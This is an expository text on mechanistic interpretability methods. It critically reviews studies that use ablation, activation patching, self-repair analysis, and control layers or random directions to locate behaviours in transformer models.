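Testing finer units can also reveal effects that coarser ablations miss. Kendiukhov (2026) argues this in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, using Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers whose input is the gene activity of a single cell instead of text. Each token is a gene. In an earlier study by the same researcher, ablating whole attention heads and MLP layers had no effect on behaviour.

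Kendiukhov trained autoencoders on the residual stream and labelled each feature by the biological process that its 20 most strongly activating genes had in common. In layer 11 of Geneformer, he ablated 50 of the labelled features one at a time, using 200 cells for each, and compared the change in the logits at two kinds of position:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\,\text{mean change at genes that match the label}\,|}{|\,\text{mean change at all other genes}\,|}$$

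A ratio of 1 means that the ablation affected both groups equally.

| | Geneformer, layer 11 | scGPT, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| Mean ratio | 8.98 | 1.02 |
| Features above 2 | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The median is a better summary than the mean because some of the highest ratios come from tiny denominators. The top feature has a ratio of 114.5, from a change of −0.208 at matching genes and +0.002 elsewhere. Another feature has a change of −2.799 at matching genes, over ten times as large, but its ratio is only 7.6 because its change elsewhere is −0.367. The formula also averages before taking absolute values, so large rises and falls at the other genes can cancel and make a feature look specific.

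The test's design also produces some specificity. Only 32 of the 4,608 features are active at any one gene, and each feature's label comes from the genes where it is most active. Zeroing a feature therefore changes the state mostly at those genes, so the logits there are likely to change most, whether or not the model uses the feature for anything biological. A second feature that is active at the same genes but has a different label would be a better comparison than the remaining genes.

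Kendiukhov also replaced the state with its reconstruction, which captures 81.6% of the variance at this layer, so every ablation removed the reconstruction error as well as the feature. Kendiukhov doesn't specify in the methods section whether the baseline run was missing the error too. If it wasn't, each ratio combines the effect of ablating the feature with the effect of removing the error.

The scGPT result is weak evidence that the model's features lack specific effects. scGPT takes the measured activity of each gene as input, but those values had not been kept, so Kendiukhov used 1.0 for every gene. The features came from cells with real values, but the test ran on inputs unlike any of them. Kendiukhov says this probably lowered the ratios.

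From the Geneformer result, Kendiukhov concludes that the model encodes its biology in directions of the residual stream rather than in single heads or MLP layers. This is possible, because a feature of the residual stream can collect small contributions from many heads and MLPs in all the earlier layers. Removing the feature could then have an effect even if removing any single component had none. Such a feature is not a smaller piece of a head, so the two tests can give different results without either being wrong. But the earlier study measured behaviour and this one measured logits at chosen genes, so part of the contrast may come from the more sensitive measure. Running the head ablations again with the specificity ratio would show whether it does.

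A specific effect shows only a little about what the model knows. Kendiukhov used cells in which an experiment had suppressed a regulatory gene, and the feature changes matched the gene's known targets for only 3 of 48 genes.

### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Instead of taking features from an autoencoder, a researcher can search directly for a direction that controls the behaviour. To patch a direction *v* of length 1, the researcher changes only the state's component along it:

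$$x_B \leftarrow x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\, v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can succeed even if the model does not normally use the direction. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the signal from the input to the output.

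Suppose we patch a run on the input 1 with values from a run on the input 5. Patching $h_1$ alone leaves the output at 1, because $h_1$ is disconnected from the output. Patching $h_2$ alone also leaves it at 1, because $h_2$ is zero in both runs. But patching along their sum, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The variation in the disconnected unit $h_1$ has pushed the dormant unit $h_2$ to a value it never normally takes. Patching $h_3$ alone also gives 5, so the output alone can't distinguish the two patches.

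MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked at the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0) in the "Mary and John" task. This MLP sits between the heads that signal which name comes first and the heads that copy the right name, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the answer. They found a direction in the MLP that seemed to carry the position of the names, and another in the residual stream after the same layer.

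| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. (Nothing in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three name-copying heads cannot read.)

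The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP shifted the output slightly toward the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in it with an even stronger effect, so such a direction does not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

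They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL and showed that an edit like ROME's is approximately equivalent to changing one direction in an MLP. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing did not find them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They consider these directions real facts about the network and see no reason why the activations should avoid the dimensions that later components ignore. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, even $h_3$ has a disconnected part, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that without that part, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20%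 of the effect.

This figure depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled after the disconnected part is removed. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than length 1, which weakens the patch, while Makelov and colleagues rescale it. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives an output of 5, the full effect. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same procedure, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden state and both reduce to it. The small network therefore illustrates how the problem arises but cannot show whether the test detects it.

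Wu and colleagues also regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since they switch about 85% in their own work. They point out that the logit difference can halve when a probability barely changes, for instance from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true in general, but here the model starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, so a 46.7% fall in the logit difference leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts. Each direction in that experiment was fitted to a single pair of facts, and they argue that it would probably fail on any other pair.

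The two groups agree about the MLP. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and switched about 4% of answers by patching in the MLP, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The two groups still disagree, mostly about how to describe a direction that controls the output when patched. The simplest way to check a claim about where the model normally stores a piece of information is to also patch the whole component. This needs no decomposition, and it gives the component a value that actually occurs on the other prompt.

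Wu and colleagues then tried to trace the position signal to single heads in layer 8. A direction fitted to the attention block's output switched about 48% of answers, but a direction fitted to any one head switched none. The two heads that mattered most, 6 and 10, together switched less than 20% of answers.

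## When the parts do not add up to the layer

Mismatches like the one that Wu and colleagues found between an attention block and its single heads are common when a researcher splits a layer, because the effects of ablating two components separately need not sum to the effect of ablating both. The discrepancy is called their interaction:

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

Here *E* is the effect of an ablation, and an interaction of zero means that the two effects add up.

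### A backup pair and a required pair

Suppose that the score is 1 when the behaviour works and 0 when it fails, and that two components, A and B, are involved.

| | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (backup pair) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The behaviour needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If a researcher reported each component's share of the joint effect, both components would get 0% in the backup pair and 100% in the required pair.

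A null result for A alone therefore does not rule A out, and neither do null results for pairs that include A. If any one of three components is enough on its own, removing one or two of them has no effect. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so researchers have to choose which combinations to test. It helps if the shortlist comes from something other than single ablations, as Xu's four heads did.

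The interaction also depends on the metric. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 logits, to which A and B contribute 3 each and the rest of the model −2. Removing either component leaves a lead of 1, and removing both leaves a deficit of 2. In logits, the separate effects are 3 each and the joint effect is 6, so the interaction is zero. In accuracy, the separate effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the pair looks like a backup pair. In Xu's study, removing the four heads together lowered accuracy by nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. Some of that excess may be redundancy, and some may arise because the right answer's lead was large enough to survive the loss of one head. Repeating the calculation with logit differences would help to distinguish these explanations.

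### Later layers that compensate

Both members of a backup pair may be active all the time, or one may do little until the other fails. For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that usually copy names, other heads took over. This second pattern is called self-repair, where later components change their output in a way that makes up for an ablated one.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

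To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at the last token by substituting values from 15 other prompts, and recorded every layer's direct effect before and after. In one example, ablating the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

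In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributes 1 logit would appear, from ablation alone, to contribute about 0.3. The paper also reports that, for layer 23, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response of later layers. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the logit it restored. At that depth, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

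Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. However, the 70% figure is an average for whole layers on factual prompts and does not apply to single heads on other text.

### Self-repair after removing one head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, mostly on a million tokens for each of the smaller models. They replaced each head's output with its value on unrelated text and calculated

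$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They give no overall recovery rate and say their data contradict any simple rule, such as 70% recovery for all late heads.

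They describe two mechanisms. The first is the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The new divisor *S′* is then smaller, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP blocks run in parallel,

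$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale masks more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for its loss.

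The replacement value affects how often this happens. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio was above 1 on 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale at its normal value during the ablation. They give a rough estimate that the change in scale contributes around 30% on average, but describe this as 30% of the head's direct effect in one place and 30% of the self-repair in others.

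The second mechanism is a reduction in erasure. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. The 0.7*x* difference counts as self-repair, but the ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution, which the direct effect of *x* overstates.

In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The repairing neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair.

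The interaction formula gives a positive value for both takeover and reduced erasure, so it cannot distinguish them. In the erasure example, ablating the neuron alone raises the score by 0.7*x*, an effect of −0.7*x*, and ablating both components has an effect of 0.3*x*. The interaction is 0.3*x* − 0.3*x* + 0.7*x* = 0.7*x*, the same as the self-repair. To tell them apart, the researcher can record the later component's direct effect before and after ablating the head. This effect starts near zero and rises if the component takes over, but starts below zero and moves towards zero if the component is an eraser.

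Rushing and Nanda think that partial self-repair will rarely hide the main parts of a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. It is more likely to hide borderline components, and on narrow tasks the repair can be complete. Self-repair may also depend on the kind of head, since they report anecdotally that it does not seem to happen for induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token.

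### Blocking a route compared with ablating heads

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, tested attention routes, single heads, sets of heads and whole layers on one behaviour. Their model, Laya, has 28 layers with 16 heads each and answers multiple-choice questions in a single pass without writing text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token in front of it. When Khan, P and Shaik moved each name to a different option's description, a version of Laya they had fine-tuned chose the option with the right name, and so the wrong description, on 66.9% of 320 questions.

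Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in every head of layers 14 to 17, counting from 0. The rate fell by 50.7 points, to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. Blocking the same route in one layer at a time lowered the rate by at most 41.2 points, in layer 16. Ablating a single head lowered it by at most 8.8 points, which they regard as within the noise because that test had only 80 questions.

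Edge blocking and head ablation are different interventions, so 8.8 out of 41.2 is not one head's share of layer 16. Edge blocking stops information from passing between two chosen sets of tokens, here in all 16 heads at once, but each head can still attend to everything else. Head ablation replaces one head's output with an average at every position, which removes the information that head took from any token.

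Single-head results should be compared with the ablation of all 16 heads in a layer, which lowered the rate by at most 12.2 points, in layer 12. In layer 16, where blocking the name route had its largest effect, ablating every head lowered the rate by less than 5 points, if at all. This is probably because the markers also read the descriptions in this layer, which pulls the choice the other way. When Khan and colleagues blocked the route to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the model followed the name more often, 86.2% of the time. Ablating all the heads in layer 16 removes both influences, so the effects largely cancel. A weak layer result can therefore hide a strong effect of one part. Similarly, a part that has little effect when tested alone may still contribute to the effect of the whole.

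Khan and colleagues conclude that several layers read the name redundantly, because blocking any single layer had less effect than blocking the four-layer window. That shows only that the reading is distributed across layers. Blocking the route in layer 17 alone lowered the rate by at least 5 points, so the separate effects of layers 16 and 17 sum to at least 46.2 of the window's 50.7 points. The layers' effects may therefore be additive rather than redundant.

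The researchers also ranked all 448 heads on two types of question and ablated the top ones together on two other types:

| Intervention | Followed the moved name | Right with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Name route blocked, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Top 10 heads ablated | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 20 heads ablated | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Top 40 heads ablated | 40.6% | 74.7% |
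| Top 80 heads ablated | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| 80 random heads ablated (average of five sets) | 66.8% | 85.2% |

No set of heads lowered the rate at which the model picked the option with the moved name as far as blocking the route did. Ablating 80 heads came closest, but it also halved accuracy on the unmodified task. Half the test questions had five options and half had three, so a model that guessed would pick the option with the moved name about 27% of the time. The 29.4% left after ablating 80 heads could therefore mean that the model was mostly guessing. Guessing cannot explain the result of blocking the route, because the model then picked the right description 77.5% of the time, up from 23.1%.

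Summing the single-head effects also overstates what the heads do together. On the questions used for ranking, the name-carrying option led the correct one by an average of 7.5 logits, and the ten largest single-head effects on this lead sum to about 23.5 logits. If the effects had added up, ablating all ten heads should have reversed most of the choices, but it lowered the rate on the new questions by only 8.1 points. The heads may overlap in what they do, as in the required pair, or some may have ranked highly by chance on the 80 questions. Khan and colleagues do not report the joint effect on the lead, which would help decide between these explanations.

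Patching supports the location of the route. Before layer 13, copying the markers' states from a run with the original names into a run with moved names restored less than 5% of the correct option's lead. At layer 16, it restored 90% on the ranking questions and 70% on the others. These results all come from synthetic questions and one type of encoder, so the proportions may differ in models that generate text.

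### Groups of neurons that fail together

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a collective effect among neurons. They compared base models, mainly Llama-3.2-3B, with versions trained to follow instructions. To find which components carry this ability, they copied the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's state towards a direction associated with the instruction.

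When Sun and colleagues ablated a fairly small group of the top-ranked early neurons, the model's performance on an instruction to answer in capital letters collapsed abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Later neurons acted more additively, with performance declining as more of them were removed. The researchers interpret the early neurons as forming an internal signal for the instruction and the later ones as turning that signal into output.

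The behaviour may collapse abruptly because it needs a minimum number of neurons but no particular ones. Suppose that ten neurons carry the same signal and the behaviour needs at least three. Removing them one by one has no effect until the eighth, when the behaviour fails completely. Any of the ten would have the same effect if removed eighth. The scoring method could also explain the collapse. Sun and colleagues measure behaviour by whether an answer passes a strict check, so the score may drop suddenly even if the signal weakens steadily. Plotting the strength of the internal signal against the number of neurons removed would show which explanation is right.

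Ablating a few early heads, chosen by activation patching, sharply lowered the trained model's performance, but copying those heads' weights into the base model recovered little of it. Early neurons chosen by weight patching did better on both tests. This would be expected if the neurons create a signal that the heads pass on, because the copied heads would receive no such signal in the base model.

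### Tests that reveal how parts combine

Take three equally important components and a score between 0 and 1. Four simple arrangements give different results:

| How they combine | Effect of ablating one | Effect of ablating two | Effect of ablating all | Score with only one left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds a third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The behaviour needs all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
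| Any two are enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If any two are enough, a component appears irrelevant both when it is the only one missing and when it is the only one left. Only the test that removes two reveals its role. A researcher who has a layer effect and a shortlist of parts can therefore run the tests in this order:

1. Ablate the whole layer's attention or MLP output, and then the whole shortlist. If the shortlist has a much smaller effect, the search has missed something or the larger ablation does general damage.
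2. Ablate each part alone, and compare the sum of these effects with the joint effect.
3. Ablate the parts cumulatively, from the highest-ranked down, and repeat in reverse and in several random orders. A drop that always comes at the same part points to that part. A drop that always comes after the same number of parts points to a threshold.
4. Leave one part in and ablate the rest of the shortlist, for each part in turn.
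5. Ablate the whole layer output, then put back one part's output, saved from a normal run.

For the last test, the recovery from restoring part A is

$$R(A) = \frac{\text{score}_{A\text{ restored}} - \text{score}_{\text{all ablated}}}{\text{score}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{score}_{\text{all ablated}}}$$

The recovery is 1 for each member of a backup pair and 0 for each member of a required pair. The single-ablation effects are the reverse, so the two numbers are worth reporting together.

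Leaving a part in and restoring it are the same operation if the test removes the same other parts and they all sit in parallel, as the heads of one layer do. They differ when the shortlist spans several layers. A late head that the researcher leaves in has to compute its output from a damaged state, whereas a restored output still reflects the work of the earlier heads. If a head recovers the behaviour only when its output comes from a normal run, it probably depends on other parts of the shortlist. (The next section takes up ablation at several layers at once.)

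Low recovery is weak evidence against a head when ablating the whole layer badly damages the model. With all 16 heads in Xu's first layer removed, for example, restoring even a head that carried the code might help little. Ablating only the shortlist, and measuring recovery against that, does less damage, as does replacing outputs with their means instead of zero.

Self-repair can affect all of these tests, so the researcher should also run the main ablations twice with all later components frozen at their normal outputs. The final normalisation scale is free to change in the first run and frozen in the second. The difference between these two runs is due to the scale. The difference between the first run and an ordinary ablation shows how much later heads and MLPs changed the result.

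## Control layers and control directions

All the effects discussed so far were measured by comparing a damaged model with an intact one. That comparison can show that a layer's effect is large, but not that it is unusual. Removing almost any layer's output changes what the later layers receive, and that alone can make a behaviour fail. Generic disruption is the damage that an intervention of the same size would cause at many sites, whatever they compute. Researchers estimate it by repeating the intervention at control layers, which resemble the target layer but have no suspected role in the behaviour.

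### The specific effect

Let $E(T)$ be the effect of ablating the target layer and $E(C_1), \dots, E(C_K)$ the effects of ablating *K* control layers in the same way. The specific effect is the part of the target's effect that exceeds their average:

$$E_{\text{specific}}(T) = E(T) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E(C_k)$$

Suppose that ablating the target lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.50 nats, and that ablating each of four control layers lowers it by 0.31, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.34 nats. The controls average 0.32 nats, so the specific effect is 0.18 nats. Ablating an arbitrarily chosen layer would have produced almost two-thirds of the original effect.

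The average can hide large differences between controls. Four controls with effects of 0.02, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.61 also average 0.32, but two of them do more harm than the target, so the target does not stand out. It therefore helps to report every control effect alongside the mean.

The number of controls also limits how small the *p*-value can be. A target that is no different from its *K* controls has a 1/(*K* + 1) chance of ranking highest, which is 0.2 with four controls. A *p*-value of 0.05 needs 19 controls, and a 28-layer model rarely has 19 layers comparable to the target. Running more prompts makes the estimate of each effect more precise but doesn't add layers, so repeating the whole comparison in other models does more to rule out luck.

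Floor effects also distort the subtraction. If accuracy falls to zero at the target and at every control, the measured specific effect is zero even if intervening on the target did far more harm.

### What a control layer has to match

A control is only informative if it differs from the target in its supposed role and in little else. Four properties matter most:

| Property | What can go wrong if it differs |
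|---|---|
| Number of layers ablated | Ablating three layers usually does more damage than ablating one |
| Token positions | Damage at every token can break a text that survives damage at one token |
| Amount removed | A larger change to the state disrupts later layers more, whatever it contained |
| Distance to the output | Later layers have more or less opportunity to repair or spread the damage |

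A natural measure of the amount removed is the length of the change divided by the length of the state, $\|x' - x\| / \|x\|$. In an update ablation, this is the length of what the layer adds divided by the length of the stream after the layer. This ratio can differ considerably between layers, so update ablations at two layers can differ in size even though the operation is the same.

Distance to the output can bias the comparison either way. After an early ablation, many later layers can make up for the loss, as they did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments. A late ablation leaves fewer layers to repair it, so it can look more effective. But an early ablation can also disrupt more of the computation that follows. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added vectors to the residual stream of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, to make it decline more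 or fewer questions. At the strength they report, the vectors worked best in the middle layers. In the early layers, the same strength often made the text degenerate, for example into repeated tokens, so Itai and colleagues left those layers out of the analysis.

All the vectors had length 16, which was probably larger relative to the state in the early layers, where fewer blocks have added to the stream. Matching the absolute size of an intervention across layers therefore doesn't necessarily match its relative size. The collapse would be easy to miss in a table of refusal rates, which is one reason to read some outputs at each control layer.

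The first layer is a poor control because almost any behaviour fails without it. Including it would inflate the average control effect and could hide a real specific effect. The last layer can cause the same problem in some models.

### Why neighbouring layers suit update ablation

The layers nearest the target match it best in depth, and they work well as controls for update ablation but poorly for state ablation.

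Suppose that layer 4 of a 12-layer model works out a fact about a word from the word's embedding and writes it at that word's position. Layer 9 then copies the fact to the end of the prompt, and nothing else is involved. If the score is 1 when the behaviour works and 0 when it fails, ablating at the word's position has these effects:

| Layer | State ablation | Update ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 0 |
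| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 to 12 | 0 | 0 |

Overwriting the state after any of layers 1 to 3 destroys the embedding that layer 4 needs, and overwriting it after any of layers 4 to 8 destroys the fact itself. With layers 3 and 5 as controls, the specific effect of layer 4 is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 under state ablation. Under update ablation it is 1 − 0 = 1, so only update ablation identifies layer 4 as the layer that produces the fact.

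Adjacent states in the residual stream differ only by what one layer adds, so overwriting either one discards nearly the same information. Equal effects at neighbouring layers are therefore expected if the information was already in the stream and stayed there, and they do not show that the target layer does nothing.

State ablation needs other comparisons, such as ablating a different token position at the same depth or measuring a second behaviour under the same ablation. Comparing depths also helps, because the drop between layers 8 and 9 in the table shows where later layers stop depending on the word's state.

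Neighbouring layers can be misleading controls under update ablation too, if they have the same function as the target. Khan and colleagues found that layers 16 and 17 of their model both read the names of the answer options. Using layer 17 as a control for layer 16 would therefore subtract part of a real effect. If adjacent layers might work together, it is better to skip the nearest ones and take controls from both sides of the suspected group, although these controls will match the target's depth slightly less well.

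### A better control that removed a result

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) shows that the choice of control can change a paper's conclusion. In the first version, from May 2026, Henry claimed that certain layers were especially good places to ablate a concept. In the second version, from August, Henry replaced one control with a better-matched one and withdrew the claim.

Henry studied 17 concepts, such as negation, sarcasm and urgency, in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept there were about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one expressing the concept and one intended not to. At every layer, the concept's direction is the difference between the mean states of the two groups, scaled to length 1. The outcome measure is the groups' separation, which is the distance between their means divided by the spread within them:

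$$S = \frac{\|\bar h_+ - \bar h_-\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-\right)}}$$

Separation rises and falls with depth. Henry divided each network into segments around the peaks in separation, averaging 2.21 segments per concept-model pair. The direction turns substantially within a segment, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 between the directions at the first and last layers. The handoff layer is the first layer after a segment, or the model's last layer if the segment runs to the end. The hypothesis was that the direction has settled by the handoff layer, which would make it a better place than the peak to ablate the direction.

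To test this, Henry removed the direction at the handoff layers of all of a concept's segments at once and measured how much separation remained at the model's final layer. In 341 of 493 combinations (69.2%), this suppressed separation more than ablating at the peaks. But a handoff layer is never earlier than its peak, so the advantage might have come from depth alone. The depth-matched control was meant to settle the question, and the August paper reports it in two forms:

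| | One control layer per combination | One control layer per ablated layer |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations compared | 382 | 493 |
| Handoff layers did better | 361 (94.5%) | 263 (53.3%) |
| Mean advantage | +41.9 percentage points | −5.7 percentage points |

The single control layer was unfair in two ways. First, the handoff side ablated every handoff layer of a concept, 2.57 on average in these combinations, while the control side ablated only one layer. Second, the control was supposed to hold depth constant but did not. Henry had matched it to the shallowest handoff layer, so it was on average 36% of the way through the network, while the ablated handoff layers averaged 64% and the deepest of them averaged 96%.

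With one control for each ablated layer, the handoff layers beat their controls about half the time. A test on the win rates of the 29 models gave *p* = 0.456. Henry therefore withdrew the claim that handoff layers are much better places to ablate a concept than other layers at a similar depth, and attributed much of their advantage over the peaks to depth.

Another experiment in the paper fits that explanation. In three models, Henry ablated each of a concept's handoff layers alone, and the deepest was the most effective in 40 of 42 cases. An ablation at the layer where separation is measured is the extreme case. If *D* is the difference between the group means and *u* its direction, removing *u* leaves

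$$D - (D \cdot u)\,u = 0$$

so the separation there should vanish by construction, whatever the layer's role. Henry nevertheless reports only partial suppression at the deepest sites, many of which are the final layer itself. Some step, perhaps the final normalisation, may therefore come between the state that Henry ablated and the one that Henry measured.

The better-matched control also has weaknesses. A concept's deepest segment always ends at the model's last layer, which leaves no later layer to use as a control, so Henry used the closest layer inside the segment. He needed at least one of these fallback controls in 453 of the 493 combinations. In the 40 combinations without any, the handoff layers won 16 times, but 17 of the 40 come from one model, OPT-350m, whose stored data are missing a layer.

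The average of −5.7 points is also unreliable because it is dominated by two models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, whose mean differences from the control were −73.1 and −145.0 points. The average over the other 27 models is +1.9. In GPT-2 small and medium, ablating at the handoff layers often increased separation, which happened in no other model. Separation is a distance divided by a spread, so an ablation can raise it by shrinking the spread, but Henry does not establish the cause. The results for the two Gemma-2 models are also doubtful. When Henry estimated directions in Gemma-2-2B from two halves of the data, their average cosine was 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models, so 250 pairs were too few to estimate the direction reliably in that model.

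Excluding all four models raises the win rate to 260 of 425 (61.2%), with *p* = 0.037. Henry is suspicious of this result because it is the only one of eight combinations of model list and statistical test with a *p*-value below 0.05.

We would also expect a near tie because the controls are so close to their targets. Henry compared each segment's last direction with the direction one layer later, and the average cosine was 0.828 where the two layers were distinct. A control one layer away therefore removes much the same part of the state, as in the state-ablation example above. The near tie is good evidence against a special role for the boundary layer, but weaker evidence that settling makes no difference, because a control just past the boundary may also hold a settled direction.

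In a less closely matched comparison, Henry tested the handoff layers against randomly placed layers in 13 models. The handoff layers did better in 169 of 221 cases (76.5%), although in three models they did better in no more than half the cases. The random layers could be at any depth, so this comparison has the same problem as the comparison with the peaks.

One independent researcher, Henry, did the study and credits the language model Claude with substantial help in the analysis and writing. The original claim and its correction come from the same research pipeline. A companion paper reports a similar win rate over the peaks, 68.8%, but Henry points out that it uses the same runs and is not a replication. Results for individual models also changed between measurements. In Pythia-160M, the share of concepts that favoured the handoff layers fell from 59% to 29% although the number of pairs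 stayed the same, and Henry could not find out why. The figures for single models are therefore less reliable than the main lesson about matching, which follows from the design.

### Random directions and the width of the model

A control layer tests whether the location of an intervention matters. If the intervention removes a direction, the researcher also needs to know whether removing any other direction from the same state would do as much damage. The usual control removes a random direction at the same layer.

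In a wide model, a random direction has very little to do with any given one. Let *u* be a fixed vector of length 1 in *d* dimensions and *r* a random one. Choose axes so that *u* lies along the first axis. The overlap $r \cdot u$ is then the first coordinate of *r*. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they have equal expected values, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r \cdot u)^2\big] = \frac{1}{d}$$

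In GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, this is 0.13%. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, it is 0.02%.

Projecting out a random direction *r* reduces the squared distance between the group means from $\|D\|^2$ to $\|D\|^2 - (D \cdot r)^2$, an expected loss of the same fraction, 1/*d*. The effect on Henry's score also depends on the spread within the groups, but it should be tiny and shrink as models get wider.

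Henry found that removing the concept's direction at the handoff layer lowered separation by an average of 66.3%, while removing a random direction lowered it by 0.07%. The comparison covers 472 combinations of concept and model, with ten random directions each, and in every combination the concept's direction had a larger effect than any of the ten. Henry left out the other 21 combinations because removing the concept's direction had not lowered separation at all. Most of them came from the two unstable GPT-2 models.

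The ratio of the two effects, which has a median of 2,552, is a poor measure of how specific a direction is because it depends on the model's width, *d*. If the target effect stays the same and the random effect is proportional to 1/*d*, the ratio is proportional to *d*. Henry's data follow this closely, so doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio. Models with standard attention lost 70.7% of their separation and had a median ratio of 2,371. Those with grouped-query attention lost less, 64.3%, but had a higher ratio, 3,176, so comparing the two groups by ratio would put them in the wrong order. The first version of the paper treated the ratio as an effect size, and Henry also withdrew this.

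It is better to report both effects, their difference, and how often the target beats the random directions. With ten random directions, the smallest possible *p*-value for one combination is 1/11, or about 0.09. Henry's evidence comes from the same result appearing in all 472 combinations, but these are not independent because many share a model or a concept.

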